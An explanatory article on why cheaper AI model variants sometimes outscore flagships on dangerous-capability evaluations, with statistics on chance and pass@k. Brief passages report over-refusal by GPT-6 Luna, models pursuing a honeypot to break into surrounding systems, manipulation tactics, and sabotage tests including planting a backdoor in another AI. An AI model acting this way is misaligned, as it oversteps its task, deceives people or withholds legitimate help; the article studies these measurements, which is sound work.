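# Why smaller or cheaper AI models sometimes score higher than flagships on risk evaluations

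## What risk evaluations measure and how model families are made

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to help decide how strong its safeguards have to be. A higher score means more capability, and so more reason for caution.

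Developers usually release models in families. The flagship is the largest or most generally capable member, and the smaller variants are cheaper and faster, often with names such as mini, nano, Flash or Haiku. The flagship is usually the most capable at dangerous tasks too, but not always. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the cheaper gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than the flagship gpt-5-thinking on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. A reversal is a result like this one, in which a smaller variant scores higher than the flagship on the same evaluation. How to interpret a reversal depends on what the score counted and how the two models came to differ.

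### What the tests ask a model to do

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the gravest risks, harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody can test for that directly. Developers test instead for skills that someone would need on the way there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an example from each of the areas that worry the company most. (A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its test results for a new model; Astra is the flagship that OpenAI released in September 2026.)

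The cybersecurity example is ExploitGym, a set of 869 known software flaws. For each one, the model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. To get any credit, it must write an exploit, an attack that uses the flaw to take control of a remote machine, and retrieve a secret string from that machine as proof.

In TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions, a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory biology experiment. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, added mistakes and described how the experiment then failed. The link to weapons is indirect and rests on OpenAI's hypothesis that practical skill learned in the laboratory is one of the main things a novice lacks.

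To test AI research skills, OpenAI collected 41 bugs from its own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% on them. The worry is that a model that accelerates AI research could create new dangers faster than a developer's oversight can adapt.

### How a score feeds a threshold

A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Most of the policies that METR, a research nonprofit, compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain such thresholds, which the developers define in words. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and High in AI research if its effect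 is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

No benchmark measures any of that, so OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance, a score at which it will suspect that a model has reached the level. For TroubleshootingBench the threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 human experts. The results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials.

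Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly sets a main threshold, called the critical capability level, and an alert threshold to warn that a model may soon reach it. The gap between the two thresholds can be large in practice. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. It then solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate complete attacks, and Google concluded that it was still below the critical capability level.

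With Astra, by contrast, OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level after seeing early results. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on August 7, announced this and said the company had paused any internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules. Astra had a perfect score on one benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from recent ones. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. By September 1, OpenAI had declared Astra its first Critical model and delayed parts of its development and release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A single surprising score seldom settles whether a model has reached a threshold, but it can prompt more testing and restrictions.

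### Tests in which a high score means something else

System cards also include many tests unrelated to dangerous capability, and a reader looking for reversals can easily mistake results on those tests for relevant evidence.

Some risk evaluations test safeguards. A jailbreak test uses prompts designed to trick the model into giving help it should refuse. The score is usually the share of attacks the model resists, so higher is better. On the fixed set of cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI used for the GPT-6 family, Astra resisted 91.5%, the lower-cost GPT-6 Sol 79.8%, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest, 87.5%. Luna's higher score than Sol's is not evidence that it is better at hacking. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores come from refusing too much in general, including legitimate requests.

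Other tests measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a honeypot, a decoy that tempts the model to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The previous generation's GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the decoy in 59.6% of cases, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 19.7%. A higher rate is worse on this test, but it doesn't measure skill.

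A model can be more inclined towards a harmful behaviour without being better at it. In Google's tests of manipulation, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a study with 610 participants found no significant difference in how well the two changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The instructions given to the model usually show whether a test measures skill or propensity. When the evaluation group Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's o3 could sabotage other AI systems, it explicitly told the model to do so. OpenAI (2025) notes in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that this measures the model's capability for sabotage, not its propensity.

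### How developers make a family

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters it has. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The simplest way to make a smaller variant is to repeat pre-training with fewer parameters. The smaller model needs less computation for each token it writes, so it is cheaper and faster to run.

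The other common way is distillation, which means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary pre-training shows the model only which token actually came next. A teacher supplies a probability for every token that could have come next: after "The capital of Australia is", perhaps 90% for Canberra, 8% for Sydney and a little for everything else. The student learns to match those probabilities. At each position in the text, training pushes down the quantity

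loss = − Σ p_teacher(v) · log p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. (There is a cruder version, in which the teacher writes out answers or worked solutions and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary text.) The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the bare text does, so a distilled model is often better than one of the same size that learned from the text alone.

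Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts problems, such as programming tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. According to OpenAI, its reasoning models learn in this way to think at length before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. A developer can give each member of a family different reinforcement learning and safety training, so the members may differ in how long they keep at a task, how they use tools and how readily they refuse, as well as in size.

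Outsiders often cannot tell which route a developer took. OpenAI says Sol and Luna use the same types of data and training as Astra, which leaves open whether either learned from Astra's outputs. Different product names can also refer to the same model. For example, gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation.

### Why people expect scores to rise with size

The expectation has good grounds. More parameters leave more room for facts and skills, and prediction error falls fairly smoothly as developers scale up parameters, text and computing power together. Factual knowledge shows the effect most plainly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 answered 49% correctly and the smaller o4-mini 20%; OpenAI expects smaller models to know less about the world. The GPT-6 family falls in the same order on hacking tests, as OpenAI's results show:

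| Evaluation | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on known browser-engine flaws) | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| ExploitBench, version with recently disclosed flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in browser engines) | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |

The advantage isn't always this large. METR estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time, and got about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Perhaps size helps less on long practical tasks than on factual recall, though one pair of models is weak evidence for that.

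### What happens during a test

A run is one complete attempt by a model at one task. A language model only produces text, so for practical tasks the tester connects it to a harness, software that lets it run commands and use tools. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. Each command and its output make up one turn. The run ends when the model succeeds, stops or hits a limit.

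Testers set limits in different units. Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested gpt-5-thinking for OpenAI, limited the model to 50 turns per challenge. On ExploitGym, OpenAI sets a token budget, a cap on the number of tokens the model may use, but no time limit. Google limits time. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had 16 attempts of two hours each, and Google counted the best attempt for most tasks.

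Testers try to measure the best performance a model is capable of, because a determined attacker would look for that too. Elicitation is everything they do to bring it out, including prompts, tools, extra training and a generous budget. Refusals are the most obvious obstacle. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that gpt-5-thinking with its safeguards in place refused every prompt in the agent and long-form tests, so anyone who saw only those scores would have put its ability at zero. SecureBio also tested a helpful-only version, which OpenAI had trained to comply with every request, and it scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of the agent tests. OpenAI's other remedy is to count each refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper estimate and raises Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench from 48.4% to 63.5%.

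The same model can also fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, so testers repeat their runs. The usual way to sum them up is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. It suits the subject, since an attacker can generally try again. OpenAI ran each cyber range scenario 30 times and used pass@12 as its main measure. To estimate it, let n be the number of runs and c the number that succeeded, and imagine drawing k of the n runs at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, and C(n−c, k) of them contain nothing but failures. Therefore

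pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k runs failed, every draw contains a success and the estimate is 1. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain success rate. With 30 runs and k = 12, a single success gives 0.40 and two give 0.65. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives only 0.33 for a single success, and on average it comes out too low.)

Some testers record only whether any run succeeded, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. Google does this for its hacking challenges, with between 10 and 200 attempts depending on the model and the difficulty. A model that succeeds on one run in a hundred has about a 10% chance of solving the challenge within 10 attempts, and about an 87% chance within 200.

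### Four ingredients of a score

A score therefore depends on the model's skill, its willingness to do the task, the limits the tester set on the run, and chance. Any of these can cause a reversal. The smaller variant may be better at the task, or the flagship may have refused more often, used up its turns sooner, or had worse luck over 30 runs. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools or prompts might bring out more. So the more capable of two models can easily have the lower score.

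## Cases in which a smaller model scored higher

In August 2025, OpenAI tested the GPT-5 family on five cyber range scenarios, each a simulated network, and described how each model did on each one. It ran each scenario 30 times. Four were "light", meaning the attack needs either deep skill in one technique or a little skill in many. In one of these, Simple Privilege Escalation, the model starts on one machine, looks for a password left in a file, uses it to log in to a second machine and exploits a badly built service there to gain full control. In the fifth, Online Retailer, which was of medium difficulty, the model must get through a shop's internal network to reach sensitive data in cloud storage.

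Without help, the flagship, gpt-5-thinking, solved nothing in 150 runs. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini succeeded in 2 of 150, both times on Simple Privilege Escalation. On OpenAI's main metric, pass@12, those two successes give it a score of 65% on that scenario, against 0% for the flagship. Looked at alone, the metric makes the gap seem much wider than it is.

The runs with hints, in which OpenAI gave the models a rough plan of attack, are stronger evidence. The flagship solved two of the light scenarios, but infrequently. Mini solved four scenarios. It solved Simple Privilege Escalation consistently and two other light scenarios a few times, and it was the first model to solve Online Retailer. It was also more reliable than the flagship on at least one of the two scenarios that both solved. OpenAI thinks the flagship probably did worse because its runs were typically shorter.

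The company still judged the whole family to be below its High level in cybersecurity, because the one scenario that mini solved unaided was easy and it needed considerable help with the others.

Nor was mini the stronger hacker in general. On more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system or program and retrieve a hidden string, the two did about equally well. They were also OpenAI's two best models on the 477 real software problems that it took from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The flagship had the highest score on three tests closer to AI research: reproducing code changes that OpenAI's staff had made, replicating published papers, and diagnosing problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. (The last of these is weak evidence of anything, as the winning score was 2%.)

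### The mixed record of o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI also published figures for o3 and o4-mini, which it released together in April 2025. OpenAI calls o4-mini one of its smaller reasoning models. It is reasonable to treat the two as a flagship and its smaller variant, despite the higher number in o4-mini's name, because OpenAI lists them as the direct predecessors of gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI describes their training in the same general terms, so it is unclear whether o4-mini also benefited from newer methods.

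The clearest reversal is on PaperBench, in which a model has to replicate recent AI research papers from scratch. The full benchmark divides the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 small, separately graded tasks, so a model gets credit for partial success. On OpenAI's pass@1 measure, o4-mini scored 24% and o3 scored 18%. The older o1 scored 23%, which makes o4-mini's result look fairly ordinary and o3's surprisingly low, so an explanation of the reversal should probably start with what went wrong for o3. When OpenAI ran ten of the papers with its GPT-5 models four months later, the flagship scored highest.

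Pattern Labs produced the other reversal. It gave both models 36 hacking challenges and reported the results by type and by difficulty:

| Pattern Labs challenges | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (average success rate) | 34% | 29% |
| Simulated network attacks (average success rate) | 25% | 29% |
| Evading detection (average success rate) | 51% | 51% |
| Easy challenges solved | 14 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
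| Medium challenges solved | 9 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Each model solved 23 of the 36 challenges in total. o4-mini did better on the medium challenges and worse on the easy ones, so quoting only one of those levels could make either model look like the better hacker. The reported five-point lead on vulnerabilities was likewise accompanied by a four-point deficit on network attacks.

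In OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tests, the flagship o3 scored higher than o4-mini at every level. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and used pass@12. On high-school-level challenges, o4-mini solved 80% and o3 89%. At college level the scores were 55% and 68%, and at professional level 41% and 59%, so o3's lead grew with difficulty from 9 points to 18. In the Pattern Labs results, o4-mini was behind on the easy challenges and ahead on the medium ones. Both sets test hacking, but their results differ on which model did better and at what difficulty it had the advantage. It would be hard to draw a general conclusion about the two models' hacking skill from either set alone.

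The flagship also led on most of the other tests. o3 completed 44% of the code changes by OpenAI's staff, and o4-mini completed 39%. METR's estimates, mentioned earlier, also showed that o3 could manage longer tasks. One part of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance work, requires a model to choose the best of several proposed fixes. o4-mini earned at most $14,250 on that part, well below every other model, often because it had misdiagnosed the bug.

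The widest gap was in sabotage. In Apollo Research's tests, which included planting a backdoor in another AI system, o3 averaged 0.58 and o4-mini 0.17. The direction of the gap is probably right, but its size is less certain. Apollo took the best of at most five runs, had only one run in some cases and got no result for o3 on certain tests, so the two averages may not cover the same tests.

In an early version of the cyber range, which had only two scenarios, neither model solved either one until OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. But on Simple Privilege Escalation, o4-mini reached every intermediate milestone OpenAI tracked without help and failed only at the final exploit. gpt-5-thinking-mini later solved the same scenario. The smaller variants of two successive generations therefore did unusually well on the same task, which makes the August result slightly less likely to be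 a fluke. This is weak evidence at most, because OpenAI warns that the milestones are a rough measure of progress.

### The families of 2026

In the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI released in July 2026, Sol is the flagship and Terra and Luna are the smaller variants. In the GPT-6 family, Astra is the flagship and Sol is a cheaper model. In a table, "Sol" without a version number could therefore refer to either a flagship or a cheaper model.

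Both GPT-5.6 reversals come from a single biology test. It has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how usually learned in a laboratory and seldom written down. Terra scored highest of the three models, at 84.1%, when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On August 6, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and ran the test again. Luna scored 82.97%, higher than Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

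Both models scored above the 80% threshold in August, so Sol's score was between 80% and 82.97%. The gap was therefore less than three percentage points, or fewer than two questions on the 60-question test.

These two results are weak evidence for other reasons too. The older GPT-5.5 had outscored all three of the July models on the test, and OpenAI suspects that the test is saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and that the difference is noise. Counting refusals as correct could also change the order, because Terra or Luna could outscore Sol by refusing a few more questions, without being any better at biology. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this adjustment raised the score from 65% to 83.8%.

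Sol came first on the other three biology tests in July. It scored 55.5% on 350 virology questions, where a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. It scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA, a set of 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench. In August it led Luna on ProtocolQA again, with 44.14%. If the smaller variants had better practical knowledge, it would probably show on these tests too, because they cover much the same kind of work and make guessing harder.

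The models ranked in the expected order on hacking tests. For its capture-the-flag test in July, OpenAI chose 63 challenges that one of its earlier models had rarely solved. Sol solved 96.7%, Terra came second and Luna third. The order was the same on ExploitGym. In August, OpenAI ran CVE-Bench, which requires a model to find and exploit flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. It ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each. Sol scored above OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability, and Luna scored below it.

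The August cyber range is the nearest thing to a repeat of the GPT-5 test. By then OpenAI had 13 scenarios. It ran each scenario 16 times and counted the scenario as passed if any run succeeded. Sol passed 83.3% and Luna 61.5%, but Sol's percentage covers only 12 scenarios because it has no result for Online Retailer. Luna passed that scenario, so readers could mistake the missing result for a failure by the flagship. On the 12 scenarios with results for both, Sol passed ten and Luna seven, and Luna passed none that Sol failed. Sol's three extra passes involved reverse-engineering a program, evading security software and escalating privileges through insecure services.

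The reversal on the cyber range did not recur a year later, at least with these models and a larger set of scenarios. There was also no reversal in the GPT-6 family on the three hacking tests described earlier. Astra scored higher than Sol, and Sol higher than Luna, on all three.

### New small models and old flagships

A new small model can beat an older large one because developers improve their training methods and data between generations. This result is easy to confuse with a reversal, but it is much less surprising and can happen even if each flagship is the strongest model in its family.

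In the GPT-5.6 results, Terra beat GPT-5.5 and Luna beat the still older GPT-5.4 on the 63 capture-the-flag challenges. Terra also beat GPT-5.5 at finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, speeding up the training of a small language model, and turning untrained open models into useful ones within five hours.

They were untrained only in that they had completed pre-training but none of the later stages. A year earlier, gpt-5-thinking-mini had scored higher than both o3 and its own flagship on the cyber range.

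Older models sometimes score higher than newer ones. On the August 2026 cyber range, Luna scored 61.5% and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 69.2%, although Luna's July version had outscored GPT-5.4 Thinking at capture-the-flag. GPT-5.5 passed 12 of the 13 scenarios, a higher share than the new flagship did.

These results matter for safety because they show how soon a cheap model can have a capability that once required a developer's best model. But they do not need the explanations that a reversal does. Before explaining a surprising score, it helps to check that the two models belong to the same release and that the developer describes one as the smaller.

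### How often, where and by how much

The table below compares models of the same generation where OpenAI published figures for both. It also includes the two tacit-knowledge results, for which Sol's score is known only within limits. It omits the GPT-6 hacking scores, which appear in an earlier table, and includes only the professional level of the 2025 capture-the-flag test.

| Evaluation | Runs and scoring | Smaller variant | Flagship | Higher |
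|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range, unaided (August 2025) | 30 runs on each of 5 scenarios | gpt-5-thinking-mini: 1 scenario, solved twice | gpt-5-thinking: none | Smaller |
| Cyber range, with hints (August 2025) | 30 runs on each of 5 scenarios | gpt-5-thinking-mini: 4 scenarios | gpt-5-thinking: 2 scenarios | Smaller |
| PaperBench (April 2025) | pass@1 | o4-mini: 24% | o3: 18% | Smaller |
| Pattern Labs, vulnerabilities (April 2025) | Average success rate | o4-mini: 34% | o3: 29% | Smaller |
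| Tacit knowledge in biology (July 2026) | 60 questions, refusals counted as correct | GPT-5.6 Terra: 84.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: below 84.1% | Smaller |
| Tacit knowledge in biology (August 2026) | 60 questions, refusals counted as correct | GPT-5.6 Luna: 82.97% | GPT-5.6 Sol: between 80% and 82.97% | Smaller |
| Pattern Labs, evasion (April 2025) | Average success rate | o4-mini: 51% | o3: 51% | Tie |
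| Pattern Labs, network attacks (April 2025) | Average success rate | o4-mini: 25% | o3: 29% | Flagship |
| Professional capture-the-flag (April 2025) | 16 runs, pass@12 | o4-mini: 41% | o3: 59% | Flagship |
| Code changes by OpenAI staff (April 2025) | Share of tasks completed | o4-mini: 39% | o3: 44% | Flagship |
| Apollo sabotage tests (April 2025) | Best of up to 5 runs | o4-mini: 0.17 | o3: 0.58 | Flagship |
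| METR time horizon (April 2025) | Task length at 50% success | o4-mini: 1h15m | o3: 1h30m | Flagship |
| Cyber range (August 2026) | Any success in 16 runs | GPT-5.6 Luna: 8 of 13 scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol: 10 of 12 scenarios | Flagship |

The table overstates how common reversals are, at six of its 13 rows, largely because OpenAI often gives only the winning score in its commentary when the flagship wins. Those comparisons are left out of the table. At least 14 more of the tests described so far kept the expected order: one for o4-mini, three for GPT-5, seven for the two GPT-5.6 releases and three for GPT-6. Including those 14 lowers the share of reversals from nearly half to 6 in 27, or about one in five.

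Even that figure depends on arbitrary choices. Dividing the Pattern Labs challenges by difficulty instead of type would still give one reversal, one tie and one result in the expected order, but counting all 36 together would give a single tie. The six reversals also overlap. Two come from the same pair of models on the same cyber range, and two from the same 60 biology questions, so there are arguably four distinct cases.

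The four cases cover all three areas that OpenAI tracks: hacking, biology and AI research. It seems a smaller model can score higher in any of them, but no kind of test produces that result reliably. On PaperBench, the smaller variant scored higher in April 2025 and the flagship scored higher that August. On the cyber range, the smaller variant scored higher in 2025 and the flagship in 2026. Only on the tacit-knowledge test did a smaller model score higher twice, and OpenAI considers that test saturated.

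Most of the reversals are small. The smaller variant led by six points on PaperBench, by five on the Pattern Labs vulnerability challenges and by less than three on the August biology test. The flagship's leads are often much larger, such as 18 points on professional capture-the-flag challenges and more than 50 between Astra and Luna on ExploitBench. The main exception is the GPT-5 cyber range with hints, where the smaller variant solved twice as many scenarios, including one that no earlier model had solved. That gap is harder to attribute to one or two questions.

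The record is also limited by which models took which tests.

In April 2025, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs all examined both o3 and o4-mini. For GPT-5, OpenAI reports these three groups' results only for the flagship. For GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the capability results from SecureBio, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular are all for the flagship, Sol, and OpenAI used only Sol to rule out the Critical level on its most open-ended hacking test. There may be reversals that no one has seen because the smaller variants were not given the same tests.

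The one-in-five figure could also be too high, because a developer has more reason to comment on a surprising score than on an expected one. OpenAI gave the GPT-5 reversal several paragraphs but covered most of the flagship's wins in a sentence. All the scores here are also for one company's models. The figure describes what OpenAI chose to test and publish, so it is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the next small model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic will beat its flagship.

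## Checking whether the difference is chance

A smaller model may score higher than the flagship by chance, even if the two are equally good at the task. This is worth checking first because it takes only a few minutes if the developer has published the number of runs and successes.

On the unaided cyber range, gpt-5-thinking-mini solved Simple Privilege Escalation in 2 of 30 runs and gpt-5-thinking in none. If the models were equally good, the two successes would be equally likely to fall on any two of the 60 runs. Of the C(60, 2) = 1,770 possible pairs, C(30, 2) = 435 fall entirely within mini's 30 runs, so mini would get both successes 24.6% of the time. The flagship would get both equally often, so the chance of a gap this large in either direction is 49%. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and 0.49 is the two-sided p-value. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant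 if p is below 0.05. Mini would have needed six successes to reach that threshold if the flagship still had none (p = 0.02).

The same test works for the Pattern Labs hacking challenges. o4-mini solved 9 of the 13 medium challenges and o3 solved 7, which gives p = 0.69. On the 19 easy challenges, o3 solved 16 and o4-mini solved 14, which also gives p = 0.69. Luck could easily account for both differences, so the smaller model's higher score on the harder challenges doesn't need another explanation.

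Two models can differ and still produce a high p-value if there were too few runs to tell them apart. A 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of success rates compatible with the results, makes this easier to see. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the interval, gives 2% to 21% for mini and 0% to 11% for the flagship.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds Fisher's test too conservative on small samples and recommends a Bayesian calculation. The calculation starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, updates on the runs, and gives the probability that one model is better than the other. For two successes against none, it gives an 88% probability that mini is better. This is probably too high, because the starting assumption ignores the fact that flagships usually do better on hacking tests, and the calculation doesn't account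 for someone having picked this scenario because of its result. Mini may well be better at this scenario, but the unaided runs are weak evidence that it is.

### How pass@12 magnifies small counts

A single success can change a pass@12 score a lot. One success in 30 runs gives a score of 40%, and two give 65%. A model that succeeds once in 30 runs on average has a true 33% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. But in a test of 30 runs, it would score 0% about 36% of the time, 40% about 37% of the time, and 65% or more about 26% of the time. If a developer tested two models with this same underlying success rate, one would score 0% and the other at least 65% in nearly one comparison out of five.

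This happened on a smaller scale to ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI model. It solved Simple Privilege Escalation in none of its 16 original runs. When OpenAI retested it for the GPT-5 release, it succeeded once in 30 runs, and its pass@12 score rose from 0% to 40%. OpenAI attributes the change to the larger number of runs. That is plausible, because a model with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each run would fail 16 times in a row 58% of the time. If the one success had come in the original 16 runs, the score would have been 75%. Two pass@12 scores are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same number of runs, and the raw counts are better evidence than either score.

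### Variation between runs and between tasks

Testers usually want to know about a skill, such as attacking networks, and the tasks in the test are only a sample of those that would call for it. So luck enters twice: in how each run goes, and in which tasks the tester happened to choose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If a test has n tasks and the model attempts each one K times, then

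variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

Running each task more times reduces only the variance between runs. Miller's example is a test of pass-or-fail tasks whose difficulty is spread evenly, so that the model's success rate on a task is as likely to be 10% as 50% or 90%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the variance between runs is 1/6. Going from one run per task to two cuts the total variance by a third, and going to ten cuts it by 60%. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

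Measurements on agents (models that work through a task with tools) confirm that variation between tasks and variation between runs both matter. For one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the total. The variation between runs was concentrated in a minority of tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model given five identical runs on 32 test points passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the agent finished in some runs but not others for 42% of the combinations of agent set-up and task. A tester can't assume that a noise estimate from one model applies to another, because *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that the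 stability of results varies with both the difficulty of the task and the capability of the model, and a flagship and its smaller variant may differ in capability.

OpenAI's error bars cover only the variation between runs. For pass@1 scores, OpenAI uses the bootstrap, which draws a new set of attempts at random from a model's actual attempts at each problem (the same attempt can come up more than once), recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. The problems stay the same throughout, so the interval can't reflect the chance that a different set of problems would have favoured the other model. OpenAI warns that its intervals can be too narrow for this reason, especially when a model has made few attempts and nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. In an extreme case, the flagship failed all 30 attempts at Simple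 Privilege Escalation. Every redraw would also contain 30 failures, so a bootstrap interval would run from 0% to 0%, whereas the Wilson interval runs up to 11%.

In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that both bootstrap intervals and the textbook intervals Miller recommends, which are based on the central limit theorem (CLT), are too narrow on small tests. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The choice of method matters little for a benchmark with thousands of questions. But the recorded reversals come from tests with five scenarios, 20 papers, 36 challenges and 60 questions, where the methods Bowyer and colleagues prefer are safer.

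Related tasks also make chance harder to rule out. PaperBench's 8,316 graded parts all come from 20 papers, and a model that can't get one paper's code to run may lose dozens of parts at once. If the parts were independent, o4-mini's six-point lead would be more than nine standard errors. (The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces, and a lead of about two standard errors is enough for significance.) On one reading benchmark with groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. If each PaperBench paper is counted as one task, o4-mini's lead is significant only if the difference between the two models had a standard deviation below about 13 points across papers. OpenAI published the averages but not the scores for each paper, so chance remains a possible explanation.

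### Comparing the models task by task

A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If both models attempt the same tasks, a tester can compare them on each task separately, and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two models' scores, divided by the number of tasks. This makes the comparison more precise without adding tasks.

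For pass-or-fail tasks, the method is to count only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed. On the August 2026 cyber range, GPT-5.6 Sol passed ten of 12 scenarios, including all seven that the smaller Luna passed, so their results differed on three. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to pass any one of those three, and the chance of the same model passing all three would be 0.25. Fisher's test, which uses only the two models' totals, gives p = 0.37.

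That is stronger evidence than the totals alone, but it still isn't significant. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only with six wins to none. Many results in which the flagship led, as expected, would also fail a strict test. METR estimated that gpt-5-thinking can manage tasks of about two and a quarter hours, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. If the uncertainty for the previous generation was at all similar, o3's 15-minute lead over o4-mini is weak evidence that it was better.

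Even when a developer publishes only totals, a reader can work out the lowest p-value the smaller model's lead could have. On the medium Pattern Labs challenges, o4-mini solved nine and o3 solved seven. The best case for o4-mini is that it solved the same seven as o3 and two more, which gives p = 0.5. Any other overlap gives a higher p-value, so no set of task-by-task results could have made the lead significant.

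### Many tests, several reversals

System cards report many evaluations, and in some of them a smaller variant will beat the flagship by chance. Suppose the smaller variant is truly 3 points worse on every test and the standard error of the difference is 5 points, which is roughly right for a 60-question test on which both models score about 80%. The smaller variant scores higher whenever chance shifts the difference by more than 3 points, or 0.6 standard errors, in its favour. Assuming a normal distribution, the probability of this is 27% per test. In 15 independent evaluations, we should expect about four such reversals, and the chance of at least one is 99%. The chance that the smaller variant leads by 5 points or more is only about 5% per test, but the chance of at least one such lead in 15 tests is 57%.

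On these assumptions, 27 comparisons would produce about seven reversals, and OpenAI's record has six. The match is partly a coincidence, because some of the true gaps are far larger than 3 points, but the number of reversals on record needs no special explanation.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how often a smaller model outscores a larger one from the same family by chance. They gave coding agents a program that predicts late flights and asked them to improve it. Three agents worked with GLM-5.3 and with its smaller variant, GLM-5.3 Flash, 52 times each. Each finished program's score was the chance that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one. The larger model's programs averaged 0.747 and the smaller model's 0.738, a difference of seven standard errors, so the larger model was almost certainly better at this task. Yet when one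 run of each model was picked at random, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time, ranging from 15% to 35% depending on the agent. Because there was only one task, all of this variation is between runs.

Someone who scans a system card for reversals should therefore use a stricter significance threshold than 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, a simple rule, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0033 for 15 evaluations. A surprising lead will also probably shrink when the developer repeats the test. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, repeat runs tended to do worse than the original run where it had succeeded and better where it had failed.

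### How much testing would settle a 5-point gap

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks a comparison needs:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A² / K + σ_B² / K) / δ²

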